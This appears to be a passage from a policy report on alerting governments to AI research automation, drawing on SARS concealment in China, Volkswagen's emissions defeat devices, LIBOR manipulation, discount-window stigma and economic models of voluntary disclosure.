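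Travellers provided much better evidence. On 21 February Liu Jianlun, a doctor from Guangzhou who was already infected, stayed at the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. Walgate's *Guangdong doctor linked to SARS outbreak* reports that six other people who later started outbreaks had stayed on the same floor. By 5 March there were cases in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Toronto, according to a timeline in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *SARS*. Laboratories working with WHO tested samples from a patient in Hanoi and ruled out influenza as more samples arrived.

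WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. It issued a second on 15 March, after several places had reported a total of more than 150 suspected new cases, and this time it named the disease and told doctors how to recognise it. China was still sharing little with WHO, so the alerts relied heavily on patients in other places, whose doctors did not answer to Guangdong's health bureau.

### Beijing's missing patients

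By then SARS was also spreading in Beijing, where officials were hiding cases. On 3 April the health minister announced 12 cases in the city. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at a military hospital, knew this was false and sent a signed statement to China's state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station. Neither used it. Susan Jakes, then a Time correspondent in Beijing, describes what followed in Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong* (2023). A friend passed her the statement on 8 April. In it, Jiang reported 60 cases and seven deaths at one hospital, and wrote that medical staff had been forbidden in March to reveal the outbreak before the political meetings. A source at another military hospital gave a matching account, and Time published the story that night.

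The table compares the official count with what others said. The early figures come from a Hoover Institution paper, those for 16 April from VOA's *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (2003), and the last two from CIDRAP's *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases* (2003).

| Date in 2003 | Official count for Beijing | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 | |
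| 9 April | 22 | Jiang: at least 120 in three military hospitals |
| 16 April | 37 | A WHO inspector: perhaps 100 to 200 in the city |
| 20 April | 339 | |
| 21 April | 448 | |

The inspectors could see that the official count was wrong, but their highest guess was well below the figure the government admitted four days later. Some of the gap may be new cases, and some was probably the patients in the ambulances and those a second hospital had moved to a hotel. WHO's team might have learned more from its visits if the hospitals hadn't known it was coming. Jiang's example encouraged other doctors and officials to talk, most of them anonymously, and enough did to confirm that hospitals had hidden patients.

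On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. It had already ordered daily reporting from every province, and it sent teams to 26 of them to search for unreported cases. By 8 May it had fired or penalised more than 120 officials. Some figures remained doubtful even then, because the statistics tended to fall when senior leaders demanded fewer cases. But the campaign against the disease worked, and WHO declared the outbreak contained on 5 July, after it had reached 27 countries.

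Jiang was a national hero for a while, but the authorities detained him the following year after he wrote to China's leaders about the killings he had witnessed near Tiananmen Square in 1989. When he died in 2023, censors suppressed the news within China, according to LAist's *Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS*.

### A duty to notify and a right to ask

WHO's member countries revised their shared rules on disease in the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which took effect two years later and added a general duty to report. A country must assess events on its territory using a standard set of questions, and has 24 hours to notify WHO of any that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", according to the current text published by the Council of the European Union. The duty covers diseases that nobody has yet named, so a new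 illness is no longer exempt because it is missing from a list.

The 24-hour deadline, however, starts when the country has made its assessment, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government can delay the deadline by delaying the assessment. In Guangdong, the investigators' report went unread for three days because no one who was allowed to read it was available.

The revised rules also address governments that say nothing. They authorise WHO to take up unofficial reports and ask the country concerned to verify them, as *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region* explains. WHO had made such requests to China in December 2002, but the new rules gave them a legal basis and set up a contact point in every country to receive them.

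Rumours are often wrong. After SARS, WHO's office for the Western Pacific assigned one trainee to scan the media each day. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) reports that the office identified 40 rumours during the bird flu outbreak of 2004, of which nine proved true. The method used earlier for tsunami alarms gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 38% for the share of true rumours. That would be a weak basis for closing a border, but it is good enough for emailing a health ministry, which takes little effort. Verification thus adds an easy step between observation and declaration, with a much lower threshold than a public warning needs. Checking is also useful when a rumour is false. Samaan and colleagues found that it had prevented some unnecessary and costly responses.

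None of this guarantees that a government will answer honestly. Keller and colleagues warned in 2009 that countries might not comply with the new rules, partly because they feared losing trade and tourism. Jakes saw the history of SARS repeated in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the authorities silenced the doctor Li Wenliang. *Connections between health research systems and decision-making spaces* reports that GPHIN, an unofficial channel, had become less able to detect outbreaks since 2010 and missed the early signs of COVID-19 in 2019. One reason was that the Canadian government had turned its attention to risks inside Canada.

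In 2024, after COVID-19, WHO's members adopted amendments that added a higher grade of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). The United States had formally rejected them that July (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025).

WHO considered the new grade, a pandemic emergency, in May 2026, when Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Its director-general decided that the outbreak did not meet that grade and declared the lower one, an international emergency. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with both decisions. The outbreak was still serious enough in late November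 for WHO (2026) to update its recommendations.

Travellers again supplied some of the evidence. Two people with no apparent link had tested positive in Uganda's capital within 24 hours, both after journeys from the Congo. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the declaration itself, lists these cases among the reasons for suspecting a much larger outbreak than the official numbers showed. In it, WHO also thanks both governments for their frankness and tells other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade. Such advice is meant to lower C, the harm a country suffers for reporting. Governments can ignore it, so a country considering whether to report an outbreak cannot count on that protection.

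### Evidence that can stay inside a company

A legislature could copy much of this for AI. It could require companies to notify a government soon after they find signs of extensive research automation, and let officials demand an answer when they hear a rumour. The SARS history suggests that the deadline should not depend on when a company chooses to assess itself, and that officials should ask questions broad enough that a company cannot hide one thing by answering truthfully about another.

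The way the world found out about SARS would be harder to reproduce for AI. Infected people travelled and carried the evidence to hospitals that Chinese officials did not control. Secrecy in Guangdong could delay discovery, but it also made discovery more likely by helping the disease spread. An unreleased AI model need not leave comparable traces, and using it inside the company does not by itself make the secret harder to keep.

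Some evidence might still get out of an AI company, since employees may talk, documents may leak, and heavy use of computing power may be visible from outside. A whistleblower like Jiang would be an employee of the company, which is why legal protection for whistleblowers matters. But Jiang's claim was easier to check than a claim about AI research would be, because other doctors could count the patients on their own wards and agreed on what counted as a patient. Two employees of an AI company might honestly disagree about how much of the company's research its AI was doing.

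Exposing a company's automated research might also change less than exposing SARS did. China's government hid the disease to avoid the consequences of admitting to it, and once it could no longer hide it, it had strong reason to fight the outbreak. A company that automates its research wants the automation. If an employee revealed how far the automation had gone, the company could dispute the definition of automated research and carry on.

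## Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed the official test

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official pollution test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The Beijing hospital that drove its SARS patients around the city similarly had to hide them only while inspectors were there. Volkswagen had designed the cars that regulators were testing, and it knew beforehand how they would test them. An AI company facing an alert system could be in much the same position.

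### The laboratory test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and respiratory disease. In the United States, a carmaker cannot sell a model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which the EPA refuses if the model emits too much. The NOx limit for Volkswagen's cars was 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 grams per kilometre). In the terms used for floods, the limit is a trigger and the refusal is the response. Nobody disputes what a gram of NOx is, so this trigger looks much better defined than any yet proposed for AI.

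The test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under the wheels while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds for 31 minutes, covering about 18 kilometres and never exceeding 91 kilometres an hour, while instruments analyse the exhaust. EPA publishes the schedule, so every laboratory can test every car the same way. Carmakers run the test themselves and send in the results.

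Regulators checked some of this work. EPA repeated the test for about 15% of vehicles, according to a white paper by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (ICCT, 2015). American rules also required checks on used cars, but those took place on rollers too. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that no American rule required on-road checks of passenger cars, although one required them for heavy trucks.

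Repeating the test could not reveal the deception. A longer record helps with tsunami alarms, but software that can recognise a test will keep passing it, no matter how often testers repeat it.

### Two modes

Volkswagen later admitted the scheme in a statement of facts attached to its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a stricter NOx limit was about to take effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limit and attracted enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that detected when a car was following the official test's published speed schedule. The emission controls worked fully during the schedule and much less at other times, when NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the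 limit.

Audi's larger 3.0-litre engines used a urea solution to remove NOx from the exhaust. On the road, the software injected less of the solution. This allowed the cars to have a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the trunk, and to go longer between services.

Some engineers objected in 2006. The head of engine development told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts of some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at detecting a test by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen added the new version to cars already on the road through a software update, which it described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

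### Three cars on the road

The study that exposed the gap began as a general inquiry into diesel cars. European researchers had found diesel cars emitting on average four to seven times the legal limit on certain routes, and the ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how such cars performed on American roads. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

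The team rented two cars and borrowed a third from its owner, then checked all three for fault codes and found none. It fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust as the car drives, and drove the cars on routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The study did not name the models, but the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015) identifies two as a 2012 Volkswagen Jetta and a 2013 Volkswagen Passat. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also put the two Volkswagens through the official test in its own laboratory.

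The figures in the table are the average NOx emissions that Thompson and colleagues report, divided by the legal limit, so any figure above 1 is over the limit.

| Test or route | Jetta | Passat | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 10 |
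| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not driven |
| City, San Francisco | Not driven | 19 | 1.2 |

The researchers also drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but were within it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

Cold engines and measurement error were both poor explanations for these results. A cold engine emits more NOx, but the laboratory test began with a cold engine and the road trips with warm ones, so the cars should have emitted less on the road. When the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside CARB's laboratory instruments, the two NOx readings for the Passat differed by less than a fifth.

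Even so, Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be set to save urea. They also warned against generalizing from three cars. They had found a large discrepancy that only Volkswagen could readily explain.

### Sixteen months of explanations

The study came out in May 2014, and in September 2015 EPA issued its notice of violation, formally accusing Volkswagen of breaking the law. For most of the time in between, Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations.

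Volkswagen employees had learned of the results in March 2014. On 28 April a group of them briefed a supervisor on the findings and on the possible fines per car if regulators discovered the software. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, heard a milder version. In written testimony to Congress, Horn (2015) recalled being told that spring of a possible breach of the rules "that could be remedied".

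CARB and EPA asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In December it offered to recalibrate the cars and began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 of them. The recall gave Volkswagen more time, because regulators had to find out whether it had worked. CARB began testing the repair in May 2015 and found only a limited improvement.

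Asking the company directly didn't always produce a true answer. In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

In August the two agencies said they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel cars until the company explained the emissions. Supervisors at Volkswagen approved a script for the next meeting with CARB that would continue to conceal the software. At the meeting on 19 August, an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted to the software on 3 September, after several employees had deleted documents about it. The notice of violation followed on 18 September.

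That notice covered roughly 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the American total at about 590,000, including cars with larger engines. Press reports at the time put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total came to $20 billion with earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars already on the road and the environmental damage. A grand jury also charged six executives and employees.

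### When disguise pays

A simple condition shows when a company would lose money by disguising its product. Let G be the company's gain from the disguise, F the penalty if someone detects it, and p the probability of detection. On average the company expects to pay p × F, so disguise does not pay when

p × F > G, or equivalently when p > G / F.

This has the same form as the cost-loss rule for evacuations. If a company would gain $200 million from disguise and the penalty is $1 billion, disguise loses money on average only if the probability of detection is above 20%. A government that expects to catch one such company in ten would need a penalty of more than $2 billion to deter disguise, or a better way of detecting it.

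By this reasoning, even a 10% chance of paying $20 billion should have deterred any scheme worth less than $2 billion. But Volkswagen's supervisors may have expected a much smaller penalty, and they had reason to think detection unlikely because the software was built to recognise the official tests. If they put the chance at 1%, a $20 billion penalty would deter only schemes worth less than $200 million.

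The condition also leaves out delay. Seven years passed between the first sales and the notice of violation. A company that discounts future money at 8% a year would treat a $1 billion penalty seven years away as costing about $583 million today. In the example, this discounting would raise the required probability of detection from 20% to 34%.

Another omission is that the people who make a company's decisions face different gains and risks from the company itself. The supervisor who approved the software in November 2006 left that post the following April, before the first of the cars went on sale. A fine paid by Volkswagen a decade later could hardly have worried someone in that position. Prison might have, but individuals can also escape punishment. When the Justice Department announced the charges against the six, it had arrested one of them and believed the other five were in Germany.

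The condition also changes once the scheme is under way. By April 2014 Volkswagen had already made money from years of sales. Confessing would certainly bring the penalty, while hiding the software would bring it only if regulators found out, and the company could keep selling cars in the meantime. Concealment therefore looks cheaper unless lying makes the penalty considerably larger. American sentencing rules are meant to do this. When Volkswagen's fine was calculated, obstruction of justice raised the company's culpability score by three points, and cooperation and accepting responsibility lowered it by two.

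### Testing cars in ordinary use

Regulators responded mainly by making detection more likely. On 25 September 2015, a week after the notice, EPA told carmakers that it would start screening for defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that improperly weakens emission controls in normal driving. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen in a letter of 2 November that it had added a new screening method to the standard tests. By then the regulators had found evidence of defeat devices in the 3.0-litre engines that Audi had vouched for in March. Volkswagen denied the finding the same day, but Audi conceded it on 19 November. The regulators had found the evidence within six weeks by using a test the software had not been written for, though they also had a good idea of where to look.

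The European Union went further and made road tests part of the approval of new models. It phased in these Real Driving Emissions tests between 2017 and 2019, using portable equipment like the West Virginia team's. ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars after the EU’s top court defeat* (2023) examined 1,400 official government tests of diesel cars approved before these tests were introduced and found that about 42% showed emissions so extreme that a prohibited device was almost certainly present.

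Newer cars are much cleaner. TU Dresden (2025) summarises roadside measurements of cars across Europe from 2013 to 2023 and concludes that the road tests finally brought diesel NOx into compliance with the rules. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not*, describe recent readings so close to zero that they investigated whether roadside instruments could measure them reliably.

European rules required road tests for trucks earlier than for cars. CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017) reports ICCT's finding that new diesel cars, which still faced only the laboratory test, emitted more NOx than new trucks and buses. But trucks had also received a tougher laboratory test, so road testing may not explain the whole difference.

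The new tests have only partly fixed the problem. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed that NOx emissions fell by about 60% when the tests came in, but most of the newer diesel cars still emitted too much. The campaign group T&E objects that European officials relaxed the NOx limit for the road test while the scandal was ongoing. The new tests also do nothing about old cars, and ICCT (2025) counts 11 million vehicles whose emissions almost certainly indicate a prohibited device.

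A carmaker could also learn to design cars specifically to pass a road test. Roadside instruments are harder to anticipate because they measure whatever cars drive past. In 2017, a project that ICCT had helped to found used them to measure several hundred thousand vehicles in each of London and Paris. TU Dresden's researchers consider such monitoring essential even now that the road tests are working.

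### Lawful ways to look better

A car can pollute much more on the road than in the laboratory without anyone breaking the law. American rules allowed software that reduced emission controls if the carmaker disclosed it and could justify it, for example because it protected the engine from damage. Volkswagen's crime was to hide software it could not have justified and then lie about it. The third car in the West Virginia study reached ten times the limit on the mountain road, but none of the standard laboratory schedules resembled that drive, so a car could exceed the limit there just because its makers had designed it for the laboratory test.

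Carmakers also had some say in which car was tested. According to ICCT's comparison, a European manufacturer could submit a "representative" vehicle for the carbon dioxide test, and the results stayed private. American rules called for testing the vehicle with the highest emissions and publishing the results, and they let the regulator demand tests of cars taken from the assembly line.

This distinction matters for AI because a company that schedules its own tests might report every result truthfully and still postpone the test most likely to set off an alert. A lawful delay carries no penalty, so F in the deterrence condition is zero, and even certain detection would not make the delay unprofitable. Governments would have to write rules about who picks the tests and when they take place, as American car regulators did.

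### A car that anyone could rent

The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission. They could get the cars from a rental agency or a private owner and test them with commercially available equipment for less than the price of some luxury cars. At a congressional hearing, one lawmaker contrasted the cost of the study with EPA's annual budget. EPA's Christopher Grundler replied that he would not blame the budget for the agency's failure to catch the cheating, the Lincoln Daily News (2015) reported.

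Outsiders cannot buy or rent an unreleased AI model, so they can test it only if its developer or the law gives them access. Regulators had leverage over Volkswagen because it needed a certificate before it could sell its 2016 cars. A threat to block sales would have less force against a company that was using a model for its own research and had no immediate plans to sell it.

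## Banks in 2007 and 2008, whose disclosures were read by rivals and markets

Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators, who could fine the company and block its sales. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks also had to worry about how markets and rivals would read their disclosures. Some of the world's biggest banks published a daily estimate of what they would have to pay to borrow, and journalists, investors and other banks studied the figures for signs of trouble. A bank that looked weak might be unable to borrow, which would weaken it further. If an AI company announced that it had automated much of its research, investors and rivals would read the announcement too, but it would make the company look strong.

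### A benchmark made from estimates

The estimates went into LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, a set of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Lenders and traders around the world used it to calculate payments, including those on swaps, which are contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments. When the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), announced a penalty against Barclays, it cited industry figures of about $10 trillion in loans and $350 trillion in swaps, by face value, linked to LIBOR.

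Each bank on the LIBOR panel had to state the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 am in London. In its *Final Notice* (2012) fining Barclays, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, described how these rates became a benchmark. Sixteen banks submitted rates for US dollars. Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and the four lowest and averaged the other eight. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade body responsible for LIBOR, published the average along with every bank's own rate.

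The figures were judgements, since a bank had to submit a rate even if it had borrowed nothing that day. In normal times, it could base its estimate on recent loans. But from the second half of 2007, lending in London for longer than overnight almost stopped, so the estimates were based on few real loans and became harder to check. At the same time, more people were using the figures to look for a failing bank, and commentators treated each bank's figure as a measure of whether it could still raise money.

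### Barclays lowers its figures

In late August 2007 the press reported that Barclays had borrowed twice in a fortnight from the Bank of England's emergency facility. On 3 September Bloomberg reported that Barclays' three-month LIBOR figures were the highest of any bank's in sterling, euros and dollars, and asked what was wrong at the bank. A few days earlier, one of the Barclays employees who chose its figures had written that other banks were submitting unrealistically low rates. If so, Barclays looked weak partly because its figures were more honest than theirs.

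Senior managers disliked the publicity, and submitters were soon told to lower their figures. The CFTC attributes the instructions to senior managers, while the Financial Services Authority says less senior managers gave them in response to their superiors' concerns, but calls the origin of the instructions unclear. Both regulators quote Barclays staff, who described the policy as not sticking the bank's "head above the parapet".

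On 29 November 2007 the cost of borrowing dollars for a month jumped. A Barclays submitter saw money on offer at 5.60% and planned to submit 5.50%, which would have been 0.20 percentage points above the next highest bank. Colleagues on a conference call expected bad press and overruled him, and Barclays submitted 5.30%, level with another bank.

Barclays' lower figure did not change LIBOR, because the calculation discarded the four highest figures and Barclays' would have been among them at either rate. The lower figure could therefore help Barclays only with people who read its individual entry.

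Discarding extreme figures protected LIBOR from a single outlying bank, but not from a motive that all the banks shared. If all sixteen lowered their figures by 0.20 points, the average would fall by the same amount. Barclays believed that other banks were understating their borrowing costs, and its own figures remained comparatively high even after it began to lower them. From September 2007 to the end of 2008, its three-month dollar figure was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time.

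The gap between the real and reported rates was sometimes large. In March 2008, after JP Morgan agreed to take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, a manager confirmed that submitters should copy the rest of the market. Barclays's twelve-month dollar figure fell by 0.46 percentage points between Friday and Monday. A month later, a submitter told a manager that he would pay about 2.98% to borrow dollars that day but report 2.74%.

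Regulators heard some of this at the time. In April 2008 the same manager told the Financial Services Authority (FSA) that Barclays had put its head above the parapet the previous year, "got it shot off, and put it back down again". According to *FSA publishes its Internal Audit Report*, the regulator later investigated its own staff because Barclays had told a parliamentary committee about thirteen communications with the regulator, which raised the question of whether officials should have realised what banks were doing.

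Barclays also misled the regulator in private. On 5 March 2008 the Financial Services Authority asked what the bank was paying to borrow for a year. The submitter intended to say 0.20 percentage points above LIBOR, but a manager preferred "like zero", and Barclays replied that it was paying exactly LIBOR. No journalist or rival would have seen the answer. Reporting confidentially to a government keeps the information from rivals and markets, but a company may also want to impress the government.

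That summer the BBA asked the banks whether it could remove the stigma of a high figure while keeping LIBOR transparent. The manager who wrote Barclays's response had told submitters to lower their figures, but the response did not mention this. In August the BBA reported that every panel bank was confident in its submissions and willing to see them published, so it kept the existing process. A bank that asked for secrecy might have seemed to admit that publicity was affecting its figures.

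Barclays lowered its figures again after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. In October its senior dollar submitter told his supervisor that he would bring his rates into line as requested, but that he disagreed and would not be "posting honest prices".

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay £59.5 million to the Financial Services Authority, $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the US Justice Department. The penalties covered two practices. Managers had wanted low Libor submissions to protect the bank's reputation, and traders had asked submitters to move the figures up or down to make their own positions more profitable. These aims conflicted in September 2007, when the bank's dollar traders wanted high figures. A submitter estimated that the traders had a couple of million dollars at stake for every hundredth of a percentage point.

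The CFTC ordered Barclays to base its submissions mainly on actual transactions and to prevent improper contact between traders and submitters. Transactions are harder to fake than estimates, although they would have been scarce in late 2007.

### Paying to avoid the discount window

Banks changed what they reported for LIBOR, and American banks also paid to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because doing so might reveal weakness. The Federal Reserve lends to banks that are short of cash through its discount window. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) defines stigma as a bank's reluctance to borrow there in case depositors, creditors or analysts find out and conclude that it is in trouble.

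That conclusion was once fairly reasonable. Until 2003 the Federal Reserve lent through the window at a low rate, and a bank had to show that it had exhausted its private sources first. The Federal Reserve then raised the rate and stopped asking financially sound banks why they needed money. In August 2007 it halved the extra charge and announced that it would view borrowing as a sign of strength, but banks still borrowed little.

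The Federal Reserve did not name discount window borrowers at the time, but their identities could get out. In August 2007 the Financial Times reported that Deutsche Bank had borrowed from the window on the previous business day. The Federal Reserve also published weekly totals for each of its districts, and in a district with few large banks a jump in the total might point to one of them. A leak could seriously harm a bank. In Britain, an official report concluded that a BBC story about emergency funding for Northern Rock had been instrumental in the bank's collapse.

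In December 2007 the Federal Reserve created the Term Auction Facility, which lent to the same banks as its discount window, against the same collateral, usually for 28 days. Its designers tried to make borrowing look ordinary. Banks bid together in an auction every two weeks and waited three days for the money, so a bid did not suggest that a bank needed cash that day. No bank could take more than a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. Banks borrowed far more through the auctions than they had through the discount window.

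Armantier and colleagues could measure stigma because the two facilities were similar. Suppose the window charges 3.0% and a bank bids 3.4% at the auction. The Federal Reserve accepts the highest bids first until the money runs out, and every winner pays the lowest accepted rate. If that rate is 3.2%, the bank pays 0.2 percentage points more than the window charges. If it had bid 3.0%, it would have lost the auction but could have borrowed from the window at 3.0% on the day the auction money arrived. A window loan was also slightly better because the bank could repay it early. A bank that did not fear stigma therefore had nothing to gain by bidding above the window rate.

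Armantier and colleagues studied the first 21 auctions of 28-day loans, which ran from December 2007 to September 2008 and attracted 185 banks. Of the 1,540 bids, 56% were above the discount window rate. Occasional mistakes are a poor explanation, because half of the banks that ever bid above the rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. Banks also could not have assumed that a high bid would cost them nothing, because most auctions from mid-March 2008 settled above the window rate.

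Bids above the window rate exceeded it by 0.44 percentage points on average, and by 1.43 points in the auction just after Lehman Brothers failed. On a 28-day loan of $100 million, the first premium adds about $34,000 in interest and the second about $111,000. These are small sums for a bank that fears a run. Under the cost-loss rule, if a run would cost the bank $100 million, paying $34,000 is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a run by more than about one in 3,000. The true premium may have been higher, since some banks might have been willing to pay more than they bid, and the auctions may have carried some stigma of their own.

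The fear of discovery also helps explain which banks avoided the window. Stigma was more common among banks outside the New York district, which outsiders could identify more easily from the weekly totals. It did not fade after other banks had used the window. This suggests that disclosure is still risky for a bank that has to come forward alone, even if others have done so before it. In the auctions, by contrast, banks came forward together. A government that wanted candid figures from AI companies might likewise ask all of them to report on the same day.

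The stigma of borrowing from the discount window has outlasted the crisis. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar found it throughout the decade from 2014 in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (2024), especially among smaller banks and when markets were under strain. It appeared months before the American banking turmoil of 2023 and had not subsided a year later. Central bankers have spent more than twenty years trying to persuade banks that borrowing from the window is harmless, but a bank that agrees still has reason to avoid it if it thinks others are not persuaded.

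### Why silence can give a company away

A bank on the LIBOR panel had to submit a figure, but companies can often choose to say nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why silence may not help them. In its example, a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can stay silent, but is not allowed to lie. Buyers reason that a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three, so a silent seller must have none. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises at least six must have exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

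The same reasoning works with many firms. Suppose their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own value but investors know only the range. If every firm is silent, investors value each at the average of 50, so every firm worth more than 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms are worth 25 on average, so those worth more than 25 disclose as well. The average then falls to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every firm worth more than 0 has reason to disclose.

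Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a wider range of cases, including a regulated firm that chooses what to show its regulator. The regulator's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

If this result held for AI, a government could learn a great deal by treating silence as an admission, but the result requires disclosure to be free and true. The audience must also be able to tell when a firm is withholding something, which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption. LIBOR did not meet the requirement of truth, because estimates were hard to check in a market with hardly any loans, and a worried bank could publish a more reassuring one.

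### Costs and doubts that protect silence

Firms that cannot lie may still stay silent if disclosure is costly. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews later models, including Verrecchia's own from 1983, in which a firm bears a cost when it discloses. The most convincing example is the harm from giving competitors useful information. Investors still suspect silent firms of having bad news, but they can no longer be sure, because some silent firms have fairly good news that is not worth the cost of announcing.

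Suppose each disclosure costs 20, and let t be the value of a firm that does equally well either way. Firms worth less than t stay silent, so investors value them at their average, t / 2. A firm worth t would have t − 20 left after disclosing. Therefore

t − 20 = t / 2, which gives t = 40.

When disclosure costs 20, firms worth less than 40 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 20. A firm worth 30 would have only 10 left if it disclosed, so it accepts the valuation of 20. A firm worth 70 would have 50 left, so it discloses. Raising the cost to 30 raises the threshold to 60, and at a cost of 50 or more no firm gains by disclosing. Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that Verrecchia also found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it harms a firm more.

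A cost that grows with the firm's value can instead stop every firm from disclosing. If disclosure costs a firm 60% of its value, the best firm, worth 100, would have 40 left. If it stays silent along with everyone else, it is valued at 50. Weaker firms would have even less left after disclosing, so they also do better by staying silent.

Full disclosure could also last in this case if investors treated any silent firm as worthless, but it would be fragile. If firms worth up to 10 stopped disclosing, investors would value each of them at 5. A firm worth 12 would have only 4.8 left after disclosing, so it would stop too, and firms worth more would follow.

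Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One answer, as Verrecchia explains, is that outsiders may be unsure whether the manager has any information to release. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure is free, but half of the firms have no evidence of their own value. Investors cannot distinguish these firms from ones that are hiding bad news, so they value all silent firms alike. Informed firms worth less than about 41 then benefit from staying silent. If only one firm in ten lacks evidence, the threshold falls to about 24.

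| Conditions | Informed firms that stay silent | Investors' valuation of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and every firm has evidence | None, except a firm worth 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 20 | Those worth less than 40 | 20 |
| Disclosure is free, but half the firms have no evidence | Those worth less than about 41 | About 41 |
| Disclosure costs 60% of the firm's value | All | 50 |

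### What an AI company might want to hide or exaggerate

These models concern sales and share prices, so they offer only a rough guide to AI companies. If a firm's value in the example represents how far it has automated its research, an alert system mainly needs to hear from the companies near 100. It would hear from them if disclosure had a fixed cost, because only the less advanced companies would stay silent. If disclosure cost each company 60% of its value, the most advanced company would stay silent like the rest.

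Disclosure could well do a company more harm as its automation advances, because rivals can learn more from it and a government is more likely to impose limits on it. Anthropic cited this kind of harm when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment. Verrecchia also points out that the competitive harm from a disclosure can fade with time. This gives a company a reason to delay publishing research findings, possibly until they are too old to serve as a warning.

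Under Dye's argument, a company has a reason to avoid testing. If it has not measured how much of its research is automated, it can truthfully say it has no evidence, and outsiders may not know whether to believe a rival that says the same. Requiring every company to run the same measurements on a fixed schedule would remove much of this doubt. In the example, reducing the share of firms without evidence from half to a tenth lowers the threshold below which the others stay silent from 41 to 24.

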